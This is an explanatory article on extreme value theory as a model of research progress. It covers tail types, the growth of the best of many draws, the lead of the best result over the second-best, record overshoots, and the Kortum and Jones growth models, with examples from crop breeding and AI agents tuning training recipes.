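# Extreme values and records in research: how the best of many independent attempts grows

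## What does it mean to model research as draws from a distribution?

Extreme value theory is the branch of probability that deals with the largest or smallest of many random values. Engineers use it to plan for floods and heavy snow. Economists have also applied it to research, because people usually adopt only the best of many attempts at an improvement. The theory gives a precise way to ask whether the biggest undiscovered improvement in a field gets smaller when many people are searching.

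In artificial intelligence (AI), the answer bears on whether progress comes in small steps or large jumps, which people in the field dispute. If many people searching soon use up the big improvements, developers can expect a stream of small gains, and rivals will stay close together. If big improvements remain no matter how many people search, a single discovery could still put one developer far ahead with little warning.

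### Draws, best results and records

Suppose an agricultural station wants a higher-yielding crop. Its staff plant a batch of new varieties, measure the yield of each, and compare the best with the variety farmers already grow. Farmers switch if the new variety yields more. Otherwise they keep the old one, and the station plants another batch. Evenson and Kislev (1976) used this example in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* to model applied research mathematically.

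Each variety the breeders test is one draw, meaning a research attempt treated as a random value from a distribution of possible result sizes. The randomness represents what the breeders don't know before the harvest. Draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from the same distribution and no draw influences another. N is the total number of draws everyone has made so far.

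The tail function S(x) is the probability that one draw exceeds x. If one new variety in a thousand yields more than ten tonnes per hectare, then S(10) = 0.001. The best of N draws stays at or below x only if every single draw does, so for i.i.d. draws

P(best ≤ x) = [1 − S(x)]^N.

After a thousand varieties, the chance that none has passed ten tonnes is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one has is about 63%. The level that about one draw in N exceeds is a good first guess at the best of N draws. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) calls this level the typical value of the maximum.

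The lead is the distance between the best draw and the second-best among all N. A record is a draw that exceeds all earlier draws (the first draw counts as one), and its overshoot is the amount by which it beats the old record. The order in which results arrive affects which draws are records but not which draw is best. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) traces the mathematical study of records to Chandler in 1952.

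AI agents now carry out much the same routine on training recipes, the code and settings with which developers train a model. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents propose a change, run it, and read a score they could not tamper with. Of 1,197 trials on three tasks, 45 produced an improvement worth keeping. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. A plot of the best score so far has long flat stretches and occasional steps, where each step is a record and its height is the overshoot.

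A new sugarcane variety replaces the old one, but changes to a language model's training recipe can often be combined. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to tune a small language model for two days, and VentureBeat reported that about 700 attempted changes yielded roughly 20 improvements that worked together. They cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. When changes can be combined like this, it is more natural to treat a draw as the size of one improvement than as the quality of the whole recipe.

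The meaning of "the biggest improvement still unfound" therefore depends on the model. If the pool of possible discoveries is finite, it is the largest one that nobody has made. A distribution without an upper limit has no biggest improvement, because there is always some small probability of a larger one. The sensible substitute in that case is the expected amount by which the next record will beat the current one.

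### Four kinds of tail

When N is large, the best draw depends mostly on how fast S(x) falls at large x, and hardly at all on the middle of the distribution. The table gives a formula and an everyday example for each kind of tail, along with a rough test of how much the best draw can still improve.

| Tail | Tail function S(x) | Everyday example | If a draw passes 5, chance that it also passes 10 |
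|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | roughly e^(−x²/2) / (2.5x) | Adult heights, in standard deviations above the mean | about 3 in 10^17 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | Minutes until the next phone call, at one call a minute on average | about 1 in 148 |
| Heavy | x^(−α), here with α = 2 | City populations, in multiples of some minimum size | 1 in 4 |
| Bounded | 1 − x/10, up to x = 10 | Minutes until a bus that comes exactly every ten minutes | 0 |

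Newman contrasts heights with city sizes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Most adults are close to 180 centimetres tall, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else of the same age, while city populations and personal fortunes have no typical size in that sense.

The Pareto exponent α is the power at which a heavy tail falls. Doubling x divides the remaining probability by 2^α, wherever one starts, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α at 2 or below the variance is infinite, and with α at 1 or below even the average is, so that "expected overshoot" stops being a usable quantity. (The probability density falls one power faster than the tail function, as x^−(α+1). Some writers quote that exponent instead, which makes published figures easy to misread by one.)

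### Three limits for the best draw

As N grows, the best draw either keeps increasing or approaches an upper limit, so its distribution doesn't settle into a useful shape unless it is rescaled. For each N, statisticians subtract one suitable number from the best draw and divide by another. Fisher and Tippett in 1928, and Gnedenko in 1943, showed that if the distribution of this rescaled maximum settles to a limit as N grows, and the limit is more than a single point, then it has one of three shapes: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. The theorem is a counterpart to the central limit theorem, under which the rescaled average of many draws tends to a normal distribution whenever the variance is finite.

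With an exponential tail, for example, the typical best of N draws is ln N, since the chance that one draw exceeds ln N is e^(−ln N) = 1/N. The chance that the best stays below ln N + z is then [1 − e^(−z)/N]^N, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution, as N grows. The only rescaling needed is to subtract ln N. Thin tails also lead to the Gumbel limit, heavy tails to the Fréchet, and bounded tails to the reversed Weibull (except for a few that vanish unusually fast near their endpoint, which also lead to the Gumbel). The word "reversed" is there to prevent a historical confusion with the ordinary Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) warns that the ordinary Weibull has no upper limit and belongs with the Gumbel group.

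The theorem applies only if the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles into a fixed shape, which doesn't always happen. For example, suppose each attempt counts the heads before a coin's first tail. The distribution of the largest count never settles, however it is rescaled, because whole numbers are too coarse. This is seldom a problem for research results that vary smoothly.

Jenkinson joined the three limits into a single family in 1955, as *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) recounts. After rescaling, the family is

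G(y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)),

and the shape parameter ξ is the tail index. It is positive for heavy tails, where ξ = 1/α, and negative for bounded ones. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into the Gumbel distribution. The wait for the regular bus has ξ = −1. The same ξ also governs the amounts by which draws exceed any high threshold, a result that *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) credits to Balkema, de Haan and Pickands. The standing record is such a threshold, so ξ determines how overshoots behave as records climb.

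The class ξ = 0 is broad. It includes the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. The lognormal tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. Many statisticians would call it heavy-tailed, because they use the term for any tail that decays more slowly than an exponential, not only for power laws.

The index also depends on the measurement scale. If X has the tail x^(−α), then the chance that ln X exceeds y is e^(−αy), an exponential tail. The same data on training improvements may therefore have a heavy tail when improvements are measured as multiples ("ten times less computing power") and an exponential tail when they are measured in orders of magnitude, so any claim about whether big improvements are running out has to specify the scale.

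### Where the model came from

Evenson and Kislev arrived at the draw model through the history of sugarcane breeding. George Stigler's 1961 work on the economics of information inspired them, and their treatment resembles Richard Nelson's 1961 treatment of research teams working in parallel.

For a long time growers didn't know how to make cane reproduce sexually, so nearly every plant was a copy of its parent and growers had almost no variation to select from. Then breeders learned to induce flowering and could select among seedlings from random crossings, which greatly increased the variance. Later they crossed plants for the traits they wanted, and later still for particular soils and climates, which raised the seedlings' average.

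In Barbados, one station released ten important varieties from random crossings between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began purposeful crossing, which produced 14 commercially important varieties within ten years. Over that decade, random crossing needed 13,000 seedlings for each success. Purposeful crossing needed 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so its returns were already falling too. These figures are good evidence that improvements became rarer within one distribution, but they don't show whether the improvements became smaller, because they count successful varieties and leave out yields.

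In the mathematical version, farmers currently get yield y, and each period the station makes n draws and keeps the best if it exceeds y. An extra draw always adds something to the expected gain, but less than the draw before it. Evenson and Kislev worked this out for an exponential tail that starts at a level θ, with 1/λ as the average distance of a draw above θ. A single draw then has an expected gain of

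(1/λ) e^(−λ(y − θ)).

The exponential factor is the probability that a draw beats y. The other factor, 1/λ, is the average amount by which a successful draw exceeds y, and it does not depend on y. So under this tail, successes become steadily rarer as technology improves, while their average size stays the same. This first answer to the question about the biggest unfound improvement depends entirely on the exponential tail, which Evenson and Kislev chose to illustrate the analysis and did not fit to yields.

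If nothing else changes, the expected benefit of one more draw in such a search eventually falls below its cost. Evenson and Kislev then call the technology exhausted. They insist that this is an economic condition, so cheaper experiments would start the search again.

In their account, basic research keeps technology improving. It can raise the average of the distribution or widen its variance, as the International Rice Research Institute did when it collected 15,000 rice varieties to breed from. It can also open a new distribution. If basic research raises θ by a constant amount each period and the station keeps n constant, technology in use eventually improves at the same pace as θ. More applied research then narrows the gap between what science makes possible and what farmers grow, without changing the long-run rate. Economists later built models of whole economies on this search, including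 Kortum in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) and Jones in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023).

### What the simple model leaves out

In its plainest form the model rests on five assumptions, and each is false of some real research.

One assumption of this model is that the supply of discoveries is unlimited. A draw doesn't change the distribution, so a large discovery remains just as likely after somebody has made it. In practice, a discovery is usually made only once, and the next researcher has to find a different one.

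The assumption of independence also fails, and this sometimes helps the searchers. Ning and colleagues ran 200 trials in which agents could see the current best score but not the record of earlier attempts, and found 3 improvements. With the record available, 200 trials found 16. Researchers who read each other's results aren't making independent draws either, though they may also repeat each other's ideas.

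Exponential, normal and power-law tails have no upper limit, but many measures of progress do. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one AI agent ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image classifier, keeping each change only if it helped. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change supplied 79.5% of that gain, more than 21 percentage points. That left accuracy fewer than nine points below a perfect score, so no later change could have matched the first, whatever the shape of the tail.

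The model also assumes that measurement is exact. Breeders grow each variety on several plots because soil and weather vary, a practice Evenson and Kislev mention but leave out of their model. When measurements are noisy, the draw with the highest score may not be the best one.

The last assumption is that the distribution is fixed, which Evenson and Kislev dropped when they added basic research to their model. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent reached the same limit as the Barbados station. After 13 productive experiments, it ran 29 more that adjusted settings, and six of these helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers then gave it access to published papers and permission to change the model's code. Its success rate rose from 21% in that stretch to 38% in the next, although it still used the same language model. The cause is uncertain because they made several changes at once in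 a single run, but a search that moves to a new distribution should show this pattern. The new successes were also small, averaging 0.19 points.

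## How fast does the best result improve as draws accumulate?

The formula [1 − S(x)]^N gives the chance that the best of N draws stays at or below a chosen level. Someone deciding whether to fund more research would rather start from N and estimate the size of the best result. Charles Jones derives a simple method for this in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. It works for any distribution whose tail function falls without jumps or flat stretches, so it covers all four kinds of tail.

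### One draw in N

Let Z be the best of N draws. Then S(Z) is the chance that one more draw would beat it. This chance shrinks toward zero as Z rises, so Jones multiplies it by N and asks how the product behaves. For any number m between 0 and N,

P(N·S(Z) ≥ m) = P(S(Z) ≥ m/N) = (1 − m/N)^N.

The first step only divides by N. The second uses the level that a fraction m/N of draws exceed. Because S falls as x rises, S(Z) is at least m/N exactly when Z is no higher than that level, which has probability (1 − m/N)^N by the formula above.

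As N grows, (1 − m/N)^N tends to e^(−m), which is the tail function of an exponential random variable with mean one. If ε stands for such a variable, then for large N

S(Z) ≈ ε/N.

This justifies the first guess at the best draw, which was the level that about one draw in N exceeds. ε measures how lucky the search has been, and nine times in ten it lies between about 0.05 and 3. So after a thousand crop varieties, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is usually between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330.

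This result does not depend on the shape of the tail because S(Z) measures rank, not size. Whatever the distribution, a single draw is equally likely to fall in the top 1% of possible draws, the next 1%, or any other 1%. The shape matters only when we convert the rank back into tonnes per hectare.

Jones found the earliest version of the result in a 1959 paper by Barton and David, and textbooks contain closely related results. He emphasizes the link between the number of draws, the tail of the distribution and the growth of the best draw.

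### From rank to size

To find the size of the best draw, set S(Z) equal to ε/N for a particular tail and solve for Z.

With an exponential tail, e^(−Z) = ε/N, so Z = ln N − ln ε. The term −ln ε averages 0.577 (Euler's constant, γ) however large N is. With a Pareto tail, Z^(−α) = ε/N, so Z = (N/ε)^(1/α). Here luck, represented by ε, multiplies the result instead of adding to it. For a uniform draw between 0 and 1, Z = 1 − ε/N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

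The normal distribution is more awkward, because no simple formula inverts its tail. The dominant part is e^(−Z²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives Z ≈ √(2 ln N). This is too high at any practical N. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, uses a more accurate formula for the expected best, which *On the cover time of the emerging giant* credits to Cramér:

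√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln N).

For a thousand draws, the first term alone gives 3.72 and the whole formula 3.27. The true value is 3.24.

| Draws from | Expected best, approximately | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | N/(N + 1) | 0.909 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Standard normal | √(2 ln N), less a correction | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln N + 0.577 | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.39 |
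| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.77 √N | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

For numbers of draws not in the table, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of N normal draws as (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. The formula works from two draws to 100 million. For ten billion draws, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen methods, gives 6.45. That is only 1.6 standard deviations more than in the table's last column, for ten thousand times as many draws.

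The table also shows how much the expected best rises when the number of draws doubles. Going from 10 to 20 normal draws raises it by 0.33, while going from one million to two million raises it by about 0.14. With an exponential tail, each doubling adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), however many draws came before. With a Pareto tail and α = 2, each doubling multiplies the best by about 1.41. So in a field with a heavy tail, each doubling adds more to the best result than the previous one did, though it also takes twice as many new attempts.

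These are averages, and how much a single search varies around them depends on the distribution. The range of ε given above implies that, nine times in ten, the best of a million draws lies between 4.5 and 5.3 for the normal, between 12.7 and 16.8 for the exponential, and between about 580 and 4,400 for the Pareto. If two fields have the same heavy tail and the same number of researchers, the best result in one could easily be several times larger than in the other by luck alone.

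### Why the lognormal grows faster than the normal

The best lognormal draw grows faster than the best normal draw, even though both distributions lead to the Gumbel limit. Taking logarithms turns lognormal draws into normal ones without changing which is largest, so the best lognormal draw is e raised to the power of the best normal draw, and it grows roughly as exp(√(2 ln N)).

Jones writes this as exp(√(ln N)), leaving out constants. That is enough for his purpose, but the omitted factor of √2 in the exponent makes a large difference to the actual numbers. One lognormal draw in 10 exceeds 3.6, one in 1,000 exceeds 22, and one in 1,000,000 exceeds 116. Going from a thousand draws to a million multiplies this level by more than five, while the expected best normal draw rises by only half.

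The two share a limit because of how the random part behaves. For large N, the best normal draw is approximately

b + G/√(2 ln N),

where b is a fixed number for each N and G is a Gumbel random variable. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, give the usual choice of b, which is √(2 ln N) minus a correction like the one above. The random part shrinks as N grows. To get the best lognormal draw, raise e to this power. Since e^y is close to 1 + y when y is small, the result is approximately

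e^b + (e^b/√(2 ln N))·G.

This is again a fixed number plus a multiple of G. Subtracting the fixed number and dividing by the factor that multiplies G leaves the Gumbel distribution, even though e^b grows far faster than b.

The same steps fail for a Pareto tail. The logarithm of the best draw is then (ln N + G)/α, and the random part, G/α, stays the same size as N grows. So the approximation e^y ≈ 1 + y never becomes accurate, and the limiting distribution is Fréchet.

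A tail index of zero therefore implies that, for a distribution without an upper limit, luck becomes small relative to the best draw, but it doesn't determine how fast the best draw grows. Besides the normal and the lognormal, the Gumbel class contains the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans. Its tail falls so steeply that the best draw grows only as ln ln N. *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems* (2020) calls the class "extremely wide" compared with the other two, and proposes a scale for subdividing it.

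The distribution of the best of N normal draws also approaches the Gumbel limit slowly. Hall proved in 1979, as Lei and colleagues recount, that the largest error in the probabilities shrinks only as 1/ln N, and that no other way of rescaling does better. Halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of draws, for example from a million to a trillion. For a real research field, calculating with [1 − S(x)]^N directly is safer.

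Over a limited range, lognormal growth can look a lot like Pareto growth. Around a thousand draws, the best of the standard lognormal grows about as fast as that of a Pareto distribution with exponent 3.4, and around a million draws the matching exponent is about 5. A wider lognormal gives lower matching exponents. For any lognormal, the matching exponent keeps rising as draws accumulate, so the best eventually grows more slowly, in percentage terms, than that of any Pareto distribution.

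### Steady growth from a heavy tail

Economists wanted to know which tail of the distribution would let an economy keep growing at a constant percentage rate. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, started from a puzzle in American data. Research employment had grown sixfold in four decades, yet the number of patents each year and the rate of productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

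In Kortum's model the economy makes very many products. Each new idea applies to one randomly chosen product, and its quality is a draw from a distribution. Producers use the best idea so far for each product. Averaging over so many products cancels the luck in ε, so productivity follows a smooth path.

Suppose the number of draws grows at a constant rate g, because the number of researchers does. With a Pareto tail, the best draw grows as N^(1/α), so productivity grows at the rate

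g/α.

If the total number of draws grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 2% a year when α = 2 and by 0.4% when α = 10. Each successful idea is harder to find than the last, but more people are looking, and a typical success still raises productivity by the same percentage.

The Pareto tail is necessary here. When patents arrive at a constant rate, steady growth requires that successful ideas improve on the old best by the same percentage, on average, at every level of technology. Kortum imposes this on the whole distribution of improvements. If the lowest possible quality is 1, the chance that a successful idea multiplies an old best of x by more than y is S(xy)/S(x). For this to be the same at every x, it must equal its value at x = 1, which is S(y). The only continuous tail functions satisfying

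S(xy) = S(x)·S(y)

are powers of x, and these are the Pareto tails.

Estimates of α available in 1994 suggested that the tail was not very heavy. In this model, 1/α is the percentage by which productivity rises when cumulative research rises by 1%. Kortum noted that statistical estimates of 1/α were generally below 0.1, which puts α above 10. An idea that passes any given level then has less than one chance in a thousand of passing twice that level. On those estimates, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of measured productivity growth. When Kortum chose parameters to match all of the growth, the model generally predicted that more resources would go into research than actually did. The formula g/α may still be right, but it is hard to make one value of α fit all the evidence.

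Growth in this model also depends on a growing number of researchers. If the number is constant, N rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero, and the growth of the best draw falls with it. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on the model, avoids this by assuming that the lowest possible quality of a new idea rises in step with the best technology in use. Researchers then start from what others have already achieved, so a constant number of them can sustain growth. The rising minimum plays a role close to the one Evenson and Kislev gave to basic research.

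### Steady growth from combinations

Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto tail, since economists usually try to explain such tails when they find them in city sizes or incomes. With a thinner tail, however, Kortum's steadily growing number of draws isn't enough to keep the best draw growing at a constant percentage rate. If the number of draws, N, grows at a constant percentage rate, ln N rises by a constant amount each year. The best draw from an exponential tail also rises by a constant amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage of its level.

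Jones solves this by letting the number of draws grow much faster. New ideas often combine old ones, as the printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of k ingredients, there are 2^k possible recipes. Jones treats the productivity of every recipe as an independent draw. With N = 2^k draws, ln N is k ln 2, so the best draw from an exponential tail grows in proportion to k. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, productivity does too.

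Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make about a million. In the earlier table, doubling the ingredients from ten to twenty raises the expected best exponential draw from about 7.5 to 14.4, and the expected best normal draw from 3.2 to 4.9. At much larger numbers of ingredients, the factor of increase from doubling approaches 2 for the exponential and √2 for the normal.

The next table compares the two ways draws can accumulate. In both columns g is a constant growth rate, but in the last column it is the growth rate of ingredients.

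| Tail | Draws grow at rate g | Ingredients grow at rate g, with 2^k draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | Best rises as the logarithm of time | Best rises by a constant amount a year |
| Normal | Best rises as the square root of time | Best grows at rate g/2 |
| Exponential | Best rises by a constant amount a year | Best grows at rate g |
| Lognormal | Growth rate falls slowly toward zero | Growth rate keeps increasing |
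| Pareto | Best grows at rate g/α | Growth rate keeps increasing, and faster |

So the combinations produce steady growth only from certain tails. Growth is too fast with the lognormal and too slow with the Gompertz, although both belong to the Gumbel class. Jones proved that steady growth requires the logarithm of the tail function to fall roughly as a power of x, as it does for the normal and the exponential.

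A constant number of draws each year can also produce steady growth, but only with an extraordinarily heavy tail, such as S(x) = 1/ln x. None of the three limits then applies, because the best draw varies too widely for its distribution to settle under any shifting and stretching. Jones's theorem still holds, but he regards this case as a mathematical illustration because it implies far more inequality between firms than economists observe.

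Jones also uses one distribution for all of history, whereas in Evenson and Kislev's model science makes new ones available. In Jones's account, the recipe for the smartphone was always in the distribution, but researchers couldn't try it until they had the ingredients, which include the telephone and the semiconductor.

### Can anyone try that many recipes?

A laboratory cannot keep testing all 2^k recipes as k grows, because the number doubles with every new ingredient. Each addition would require as many new experiments as the laboratory had already run. Ning and colleagues' agents ran 1,197 training trials, enough to test every combination of only ten changes.

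Martin Weitzman had already built this limit into a model of combined ideas in 1998. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, shows how the limit arises with an example that starts with 100 ideas. Every pair is tested, and 1% of the pairs yield a useful new idea that can enter later pairs. Growth is gradual for several rounds, but by period 6 there are 153 million new pairs to test. At a million dollars a test, the entire output of the American economy in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. From then on, the testing budget limits progress, and the supply of possible ideas hardly matters.

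If every draw costs money, thin tails become a problem again. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that getting a result above 5 from a standard normal distribution takes more than three million draws on average. As the target rises, the number of draws needed grows faster than a steadily growing economy can pay for, so progress slows.

Jones replies that patent counts fit his model better than Kortum's. He also argues that people can reject most recipes without trying them. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every line, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered an inventor's mind. In the simplest version of Jones's model, the number of recipes that beat the current best grows only in proportion to the number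 of researchers, so each researcher would have to spend time on a constant number of promising ideas. Jones adds that research teams have been getting larger, which may be how people cope with evaluating the harder recipes.

The reply is reasonable, but it changes what counts as a draw, because people now dismiss most of the 2^k recipes without trying them. Dismissing a fixed share isn't enough. If people can rule out 999 recipes in every thousand at a glance, the number left still doubles with each new ingredient. To keep that number from growing, their judgement would have to become twice as selective each time, without throwing away the best recipe. Chess players develop their judgement over thousands of finished games, but researchers in a new field have far fewer results to learn from.

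*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which judgement fails to keep up as combinations of ideas multiply. People become less able to search the combinations, and growth slows but does not stop. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that AI can remove this limit in the long run, though it could postpone it. With 266 ideas, there are about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe, and the American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes.

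Jones's result is therefore most useful where people can tell good combinations from bad ones with little effort. Where each attempt is an experiment that takes money or computing time, N can grow only as fast as the number of experiments. If the tail is thin, progress then slows unless basic research shifts the distribution or researchers get better at choosing what to try.

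## How far ahead of the second-best result is the best one?

A laboratory with the best result in its field has a large advantage only if the second-best result is much worse. The gap between the two results, called the lead, depends on the tail of the distribution, as does the growth of the best draw. The lead is easiest to calculate when the tail is exponential.

### Putting exponential draws in order

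If a waiting time is exponential, the time already waited does not affect how much longer the wait is likely to be. For example, if such waits between telephone calls average one minute and no call has come for five minutes, the expected further wait is still one minute.

Now imagine N such telephones, each waiting for its first call. Their waiting times are N exponential draws, and the phones ring in order from the shortest wait to the longest. The first ring takes 1/N minutes on average, because calls are arriving at N phones at once. The other N − 1 phones are then in the same position as if someone had just switched them on, so the next ring takes another 1/(N − 1) minutes on average. This continues until one phone is left, which takes a further minute on average to ring.

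So the gaps between successive draws, from the smallest to the largest, are

E₁/N, E₂/(N − 1), …, E_N/1,

where the E's are independent exponential variables with mean one. This is Rényi's representation, which the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published in *On the theory of order statistics* (1953). Koski, in *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables*, gives a short proof along with the argument from memorylessness.

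These gaps add up to the best draw. The last gap is the best draw's lead over the second-best, and it averages one unit whether there have been two draws or a billion. One unit is the scale of the tail, which is the average distance of a draw above the tail's starting level. More research therefore raises the best and second-best results by the same expected amount.

The lead still varies a lot from one search to another. It exceeds one unit 37% of the time and three units 5% of the time. Henze (2026), in *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers*, calculated that the lead is the widest gap in the whole ranking with probability 0.516 when N is large. For ten draws, the probability is 0.518.

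### The lead under other tails

For other distributions, consider what the last of N draws contributes. It has a 1/N chance of being the best, because each of the N draws is equally likely to be the largest. If it is the best, it raises the previous best by exactly the lead. Otherwise it changes nothing. So

expected lead = N × (expected best of N draws − expected best of N − 1 draws).

For large N, the expected gap between the best and second-best results is the slope of the expected best plotted against ln N. The best of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so the expected gap is roughly 1/√(2 ln N).

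| Draws from | Expected lead | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1/(N + 1) | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Standard normal | about 1/√(2 ln N) | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | half the expected best | 2.8 | 28 | 886 |

N uniform draws cut the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 pieces, including the two at the ends. Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2017) note in *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* that these pieces are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the joint distribution of their lengths. The lead is one of these pieces, so it has the same average length as the others, 1/(N + 1).

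For a Pareto tail, take logarithms. The logarithm of a Pareto draw is exponential with mean 1/α, so the logarithm of the best draw exceeds that of the second best by an exponential amount with mean 1/α at every N. Undoing the logarithm turns this difference into a ratio, and

P(best ÷ second best > r) = r^(−α), for r of at least 1.

The ratio of the best draw to the second best has the same distribution at every N, with mean α/(α − 1) if α is above 1. With α = 2 the ratio averages 2, but in half of all searches it is below 1.41. Because this distribution stays the same while both draws grow as N^(1/α), the difference between them also grows as N^(1/α).

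The best result can be only slightly ahead of the second best even when the tail is heavy. The productivity data that Kortum discussed imply an α above 10, and at α = 10 the best draw is on average only 11% larger than the second best.

The statistician Francis Galton studied the winner's lead over the runner-up in 1902 to decide how to divide prize money between them. He made each prize proportional to the competitor's margin over third place, which gave a ratio of about three to one. Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* gives more accurate averages for normally distributed competitors. Among 100 of them, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.360 standard deviations, and the runner-up leads third place by 0.202. The ratio of first prize to second is 2.6 for ten competitors, 2.8 for 100 and 2.9 for 1,000.

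Rényi's representation explains why the ratio approaches three. With exponential draws, the top two gaps average 1 and 1/2, so on average the best draw is 1.5 units above the third-best and the second-best is 0.5 above it. Across the top few draws, a normal tail is nearly exponential, and more so as N grows. Nagaraja and colleagues show that the top gaps become independent and exponential in the limit for distributions in the Gumbel class, but not for heavy tails. With a heavy tail, when the second-best result is high, the best usually leads it by a large margin.

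### How far a new record beats the old one

The lead is the gap between the best and second-best draws after N attempts. The overshoot is the amount by which a single draw beats the current record r. If a draw beats r, the chance that it does so by more than y is S(r + y)/S(r), which also determines the average overshoot.

Insurers use the same average to price policies that pay only for losses above a threshold, and statisticians call it the mean excess. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, give a formula for the generalized Pareto family, which describes the excesses over a high threshold for most of the distributions in common use:

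average overshoot = (β + ξr)/(1 − ξ).

Here β is a scale and ξ is the tail index, which must be below 1. The overshoot is therefore linear in r, and the sign of ξ determines whether it rises or falls.

- With an exponential tail, ξ = 0 and the average overshoot is β at every record, as in Evenson and Kislev's example.
- With a Pareto tail that starts at 1, the formula becomes r/(α − 1), as *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) also derives. With α = 2 the next record is on average twice the current one, and with α = 3 it is one and a half times as large.
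- With a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, ξ = −1 and a new record covers half the remaining distance to the limit, on average.

The normal distribution also has ξ = 0, but it is not in the generalized Pareto family, and its tail only approaches that family at high thresholds. Its average overshoot is 0.37 at a record of 2 and 0.23 at a record of 4, and is close to 1/r when the record r is large.

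With a normal distribution, the expected margin by which the next record beats the current one shrinks slowly as research accumulates. It is about 0.27 standard deviations after a thousand draws and about 0.19 after a million. A thousand times as much research therefore reduces the size of the next improvement by less than a third, but it has a much larger effect on how long the field has to wait for that improvement.

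The difference between constant and proportional overshoots also allows patent counts to distinguish Jones's growth model from Kortum's. With Kortum's Pareto tail, a constant flow of about 40,000 valuable ideas in 1915, 1950 and 1985 could sustain constant growth, while Jones's thinner tails require ever more successes. *Recipes and Economic Growth* cites rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers as evidence for thinner tails. This evidence is indirect, because a patent is not necessarily a record, and changes in patent law or academic publishing can also raise the counts.

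When a draw sets a record, its lead equals its overshoot, because the old record becomes the second-best result. Later draws can land between the two and narrow the lead. But with i.i.d. draws, the expected lead after N draws is the same whether the best result came early or late, because the order of arrival is independent of the sizes. Records that survive for a long time tend to have started with a large lead, which offsets the narrowing.

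### Why the unit matters

Changing the measurement scale can change whether the steps between records grow or shrink, but it doesn't change which draw is best or when a record occurs, as long as better results still get higher numbers.

Suppose three successive records in training efficiency cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard to a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original.

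| Computing power needed | Efficiency multiplier | Doublings of efficiency | Computing power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 1/8 | 8 | 3 | 87.5% |

The steps between multipliers of 2, 4 and 8 grow from 2 to 4, but both steps are 1 when measured in doublings, and they shrink from 25 percentage points to 12.5 when measured as the share of computing power saved. A Pareto tail in the multiplier becomes an exponential tail in doublings and a bounded tail, (1 − s)^α, in the share saved, s. The same set of results can thus have a positive, zero or negative tail index, depending on the scale.

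Training efficiency is best measured on a logarithmic scale, in doublings or orders of magnitude. The effects of separate improvements multiply when combined, at least roughly, so their logarithms add. If neither interferes with the other, a change that saves 20% of training compute and another that saves 10% together leave 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the original compute.

The logarithm also doesn't depend on the size of the training run. The changes Karpathy's agent found saved 0.22 hours, or about a sixth of a doubling. If they cut the same fraction of the time from a run a thousand times as long, they would save 220 hours, but the improvement in the method would be no larger. The hours saved may still be the more useful number for whoever pays for the run.

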